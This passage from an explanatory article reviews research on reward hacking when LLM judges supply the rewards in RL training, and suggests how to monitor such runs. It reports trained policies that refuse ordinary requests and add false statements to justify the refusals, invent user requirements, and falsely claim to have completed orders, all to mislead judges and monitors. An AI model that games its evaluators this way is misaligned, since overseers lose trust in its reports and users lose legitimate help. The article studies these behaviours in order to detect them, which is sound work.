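In an ordinary training run, nobody can see r and B separately, so the researchers added a bias of their own. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for every reply with a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. They tried four features on two sets of tasks, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

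Hacking started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good replies. In the instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words were about as common in successful replies as in failed ones (odds ratio 1.09), and hacking started at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful replies (odds ratio 0.53), and hacking started at step 478. Six runs can only suggest a pattern, but this one makes sense because training on good replies also reinforces other features that occur in them.

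On the medical test HealthBench, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. A real judge's biases are probably smaller than this bonus, but there are more of them.

### A controlled experiment with three policies

A natural remedy is to use a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether it helps for the judge to reason in writing before scoring. They treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the correct "gold standard". They trained smaller judges to imitate this model, then used those judges' scores as rewards to train policies. This let them compare each policy's reward with its gold-standard score at any point in training.

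#### The judges and the policies

The gold-standard judge scored replies to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The researchers used these to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and score. They then practised with GRPO, using the reward

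1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s the correct one. A score that the software couldn't use earned −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to keep to the format, cutting unusable answers from 5–10% to under 1%.

The three policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, writing eight replies to each instruction, with the judge's expected score as the reward. The gold-standard judge then scored their replies to 1,000 new instructions.

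A run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 processors, or about 7,700 processor-hours, and half of the processors were for the judge. Pairwise judging took about six times as long.

#### Agreement did not predict the result

With non-reasoning judges of every size, the policies' rewards climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. These scores peaked higher and later with larger judges, but still fell. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising.

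The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold standard (Krippendorff's α on 738 test examples) and what happened when those judges supplied the reward.

| Judge | Agreement | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, long reasoning | 0.859 | Gold-standard scores kept rising |
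| 8B, long reasoning | 0.893 | Gold-standard scores kept rising |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 0.860 | Better than short reasoning, worse than long |
| 8B, short reasoning | 0.799 | More severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from GRPO alone | 0.860 | Reward hacking |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, and that judge led to reward hacking. Three other judges all had agreement of about 0.86, but each produced a different result.

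The gold-standard judge wrote the rubrics for each instruction, so they should have been about as suitable as this experiment allowed. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 14B judge, showed similar reward hacking at all four penalty strengths.

#### What the researchers found when they read the outputs

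The policies' outputs cast doubt on the reasoning judges' apparent success. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B after training it with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added false statements that made the refusals look justified and well handled. The gold-standard judge treated these statements as true and gave the outputs high scores.

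The judge's instructions already said to mark down any output crafted to obtain a high score. The researchers made several further changes to target this behaviour, but the judge still missed it. The policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly at first, then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, probably because the policies had found an effective way to mislead the judge.

The same behaviour also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, which uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the trained Llama scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard technical questions, almost level with OpenAI's o3. That version also misled the judge, partly by inventing requirements that the user never stated. The two Qwen policies did not do as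 well.

Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning judge had to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning to get these high scores. It probably copied that judge's weaknesses too, so outputs that misled one also misled the other. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge from another company would have made the same mistake.

People did not score the policies at regular intervals, so we can't tell how much real quality the reasoning judges added before misleading outputs became dominant. The experiment does show that a second, stronger judge is not enough to detect reward hacking. The researchers would have concluded that reasoning judges solved the problem if they had relied only on the gold standard's scores.

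### A case from dialogue

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* shows the problem in conversation. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B, had to write the next line of an everyday dialogue as a person would. It wrote 16 possible lines for each context, and a judge compared each with the line a person had written.

The researchers had people annotate 50 samples and tested how well judges agreed with them on four qualities. Even the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated only weakly with people on intention and style, but its correlations were above 0.5 on similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The researchers therefore sensibly rewarded only meaning and completeness.

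Claude was too expensive to use in training, so Qwen2.5-3B also served as the judge. On 100 samples, its scores correlated with Claude's above 0.5 on both qualities. This is weaker support for using Qwen as a judge than it seems. If Qwen's scores correlate with Claude's at 0.6, and Claude's correlate with people's at 0.6, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

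The table compares the judge-trained models with two alternatives that learned directly from the human lines. In a blind test, two annotators chose between a model's line and the human one for 100 contexts. The log-probability measures how much probability a model assigns to the real human lines, and values nearer zero mean higher probability.

| Training | Log-probability of human lines | Preferred to the human line |
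|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning before the reply | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on human lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making human lines more likely | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but the judge-trained models won none of the human comparisons, which leaves little doubt that they got worse. The log-probabilities alone wouldn't prove this, because reinforcement learning often narrows what a model writes.

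The judge-trained models wrote far too much, restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions, offered several alternative replies at once, or copied recent turns. A reward for completeness would encourage this because a long reply is more likely to contain whatever the human line contained. Claude was harder to mislead with these crude tricks, and the shop's larger judge might be too, but the study is a warning against choosing rewards only by their correlation with human judgments before training.

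### Judgment quality and usefulness in training

A judge can also be more useful in training without being more accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B as judges, and varied how the judges answered. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies. The two policies, two judges and four tests gave 16 comparisons for each change.

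When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. With the weaker judge, ratings led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons. The total of 10 out of 16 could easily be due to chance, so the case for ratings depends on having a capable judge.

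Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best training result in 12 of the 16 cases, counting ties. It also made the explanations more consistent with the verdicts in seven of eight settings, so the order that produced better explanations was mostly also the better one for training. If a weak judge has to explain first, its explanation may lead it to a wrong verdict. Long reasoning did help in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but their judges had been trained to reason, while these had only been told to write an explanation.

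Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and separate calls led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. These results modestly favor separate calls for training.

Most of these differences are small, and models supplied all the labels treated as correct. GPT-OSS-120B helped set the labels for judging accuracy and also graded the policies. The study therefore can't show whether a person would prefer the policies trained with ratings. It does suggest that a developer choosing a judge for training should run short trials with the real policy instead of relying on the judge's accuracy on stored outputs.

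### How rubric rewards go wrong

Rubrics define a judge's task more clearly, but a model can learn to exploit them too during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as met from a rubric that omits something important.

#### Criteria that the judge wrongly passes

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) supplying the reward. Every 25 steps, three judges from different companies checked the results. The researchers then looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check:

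exploitation rate = weight of new passes that all three judges reject / weight of all new passes

If the shop's judge newly passes 200 equally weighted criteria and all three checking judges reject 80 of them, the rate is 40%. This measure focuses on what training is currently teaching the policy. It is also conservative, because a bad pass isn't counted if even one checking judge mistakenly accepts it.

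With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The policy trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench, where it was still improving at the last checkpoint. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

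The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- The judge passed a criterion with several parts when the output met only some of them (36%).
- It gave credit for something that the output only implied (35%).
- It accepted a related point instead of the one required (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, with nearly the same mix of types. The shop can avoid some of them by splitting criteria that combine requirements. "Confirms the address and states the delivery time" should be two criteria, since a judge might otherwise pass an assistant that only confirms the address.

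#### What the rubric leaves out

A strong judge didn't stop the model from exploiting the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they assessed the answers without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something, so the model could score well by including more.

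The same could happen to the shop's assistant if its rubric gives points for the address, the delivery time and the returns policy but never takes any away for too much detail. A person, or a judge without the rubric, would be more likely to notice the excess.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a developer can't fix them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose an audit to find the most urgent one before training. For each known kind of bad output, they calculate

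exposure = outputs per step × how often the policy produces it × how often the judge accepts it

Exposure is the number of wrongly rewarded outputs to expect per step at the start of training. Suppose the shop's assistant falsely claims to have ordered a replacement in 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts 30% of these claims. With 512 attempts per step, the exposure is 512 × 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 3.1. If the assistant gives an empty reassurance in only 0.1% of attempts, but the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is about 0.46. The shop should therefore fix the judge's handling of false claims first, even though the judge is much worse at catching empty reassurances.

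Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges and 14 known kinds of worthless answer. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in 36 main runs, and it exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the first kind of worthless answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and was the policy's most frequent kind in only two.

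A judge's accuracy was again a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it came from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in only one.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. This fits the earlier arithmetic for groups in which the judge wrongly passes a single failed attempt. The shop should therefore pay closest attention to situations where its assistant usually fails.

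#### How far the result applies

The researchers had to plant the bad patterns because, without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 kinds, and none of the three unplanted control runs led to exploitation. In most runs, the planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy. In six further runs they made up only 3–3.8%, and in all six, exposure again identified the pattern that was exploited first.

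Exposure also predicts only what happens first. In three of four runs designed so that frequency and acceptance favored different patterns, the other planted pattern later replaced the first. A larger policy could also find something that isn't on the list. The 12-out-of-12 result may not carry over to conversations, where bad outputs are harder to define than an answer with no mathematics in it.

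The audit is still small enough for the shop to try. Before training, the shop can sample a few thousand attempts from the assistant, have people check the ones the judge passed, and count the wrong passes in each failure category. The categories with the highest counts are the most exposed.

### Monitoring a training run

The shop could combine the findings above into the following procedure. The numbers are suggestions, not tested settings.

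1. Before training, set aside 500 situations, choose an independent judge, and write down what will stop the run.
2. Every 50 steps, have the independent judge score the assistant's replies to these situations.
3. Every 100 steps, and whenever the reward suddenly rises faster, have people read a random sample blind.
4. If either check shows a decline, stop and return to the best saved version.
5. Correct the judge or the rubric before training continues.

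#### An independent judge

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for using a second judge. The study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade their answers every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%.

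A difference between the judges' scores at any one time may only mean that one judge is stricter. A fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises, so the developer should look for the point where the scores start to move in opposite directions.

Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, checking 500 replies with Claude costs as much as 10,000 judgments by GPT-4o-mini. The shop's training judge makes 25,600 judgments in 50 steps, so the checks would add about 39% to the cost of judging.

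The earlier advice to use a different model family applies here too. The independent judge also should not have been used to train the training judge; Liu and colleagues' gold-standard judge had been used this way. Even a suitable judge will miss outputs that mislead both it and the training judge.

#### Blind reading by people

Human readers found the failure that the gold-standard judge missed in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and human comparisons showed that the judge-trained dialogue models had become worse than the original. Neither finding needed more than about 100 examples per model.

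For each check, the shop could have people compare 50 pairs of replies, one from the assistant before training and one from the current version, without knowing which is which or seeing the judge's verdicts. If they prefer the current version in 17 or fewer of the 50 pairs, the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Reading 50 replies from the current version also gives a 92% chance of seeing at least one case of a bad habit that affects 5% of its replies.

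Readers can still miss a rare fault or a false statement that they can't check. If the assistant says it has ordered a lampshade, they need to see the order record to know whether it did. Readers should also look separately at some of the highest-scored outputs, because misleading outputs will become concentrated there first.

#### When to stop

In most of these experiments the training reward kept rising, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. The shop could instead stop when the independent judge's score has not beaten its previous best for three checks in a row, and then return to the version with the best score.

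This simple rule may help more than changing the training method. Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. All attempts at the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

| Claude's score, 8-billion-parameter model | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best checkpoint | 31.2 | 67.5 |
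| Ordinary training, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria ignored, average over steps 400–600 | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at the best checkpoint would have given higher scores than continuing with this remedy. The comparison is slightly biased towards stopping, because Yang and colleagues identified the best checkpoint from the same scores reported in the table. Scores on medical questions fell by only about three points on 1,000 prompts, and a check on 500 situations could miss a decline that small.

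Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, have it write ten replies per question, and calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write each reply with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

Both log-probabilities are averages per token. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In four runs, Δ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the three checking judges and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving midway through training, while the reward was still rising. But Δ depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

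A stopping rule based only on the gold-standard score would never have ended Liu and colleagues' runs with the strongest reasoning judges, so poor results from blind reading need to be enough on their own to stop training. A short trial also gives limited reassurance, because the rapid rise in those runs came only after 700 steps or more.

#### Training the judge again

When people find outputs that mislead the judge, developers can label them, add them to the judge's training data, and resume training the assistant from a version saved before the problem appeared. Liu and colleagues suggest repeated updates like these, along with using several judges or prompts, but didn't test them.

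Indirect evidence suggests that fixing one flaw at a time won't achieve much. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a rule rejected the pattern that the policy would otherwise have exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then the policy exploited another pattern. Liu and colleagues added warnings to their judge's instructions after seeing misleading outputs in early trials, but the policy still learned other ways to mislead the judge. New training data for the judge should therefore cover many kinds of bad output, with enough good replies to keep it from rejecting good ones too often. Going by Liu and colleagues' figures, training one of their reasoning judges took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, so a small team couldn't retrain a judge every few hundred steps.

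Other projects try to make the judge harder to mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses an opponent to give the judge counterarguments to the policy's answer, and reports less reward hacking and higher peak accuracy than with a single policy. It measured these results against known correct answers, so the method would need a separate test on conversations, where there may be no clear position to argue against.

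Another option is a separate monitor that checks only for reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses one that scores each response from 0 to 10, with instructions to judge what the response does and ignore what it claims to do. This instruction is sensible, given how Liu and colleagues' policies misled their judges. But a monitor is also a language model, and if its score becomes part of the reward, training can exploit its mistakes too.

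#### Rewards that software can check

Some parts of the reward don't need a judge. The shop's software can check the order database to see whether the assistant ordered the right lampshade, and the wording of the reply can't change the result.

How the shop combines this check with the judge's score matters. Let c be 1 if the right order exists and 0 if not, and let J be the judge's score from 0 to 1. Suppose two attempts both order nothing, but one misleads the judge into giving it 1 while the other is honest and gets 0.4. The average, (c + J) / 2, gives them 0.5 and 0.2, so training favours the misleading one. The product, c × J, gives both 0, which removes this incentive but makes rewards sparser, so the shop could begin with situations that the assistant already handles fairly often.

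This is only arithmetic, and the one relevant result from dialogue is discouraging. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared. Length is easy to measure but is a poor sign of a reply's quality. An order record is much closer to what the customer wants, though it can't show whether the assistant was polite, gave the right delivery date, or asked for the order number again.
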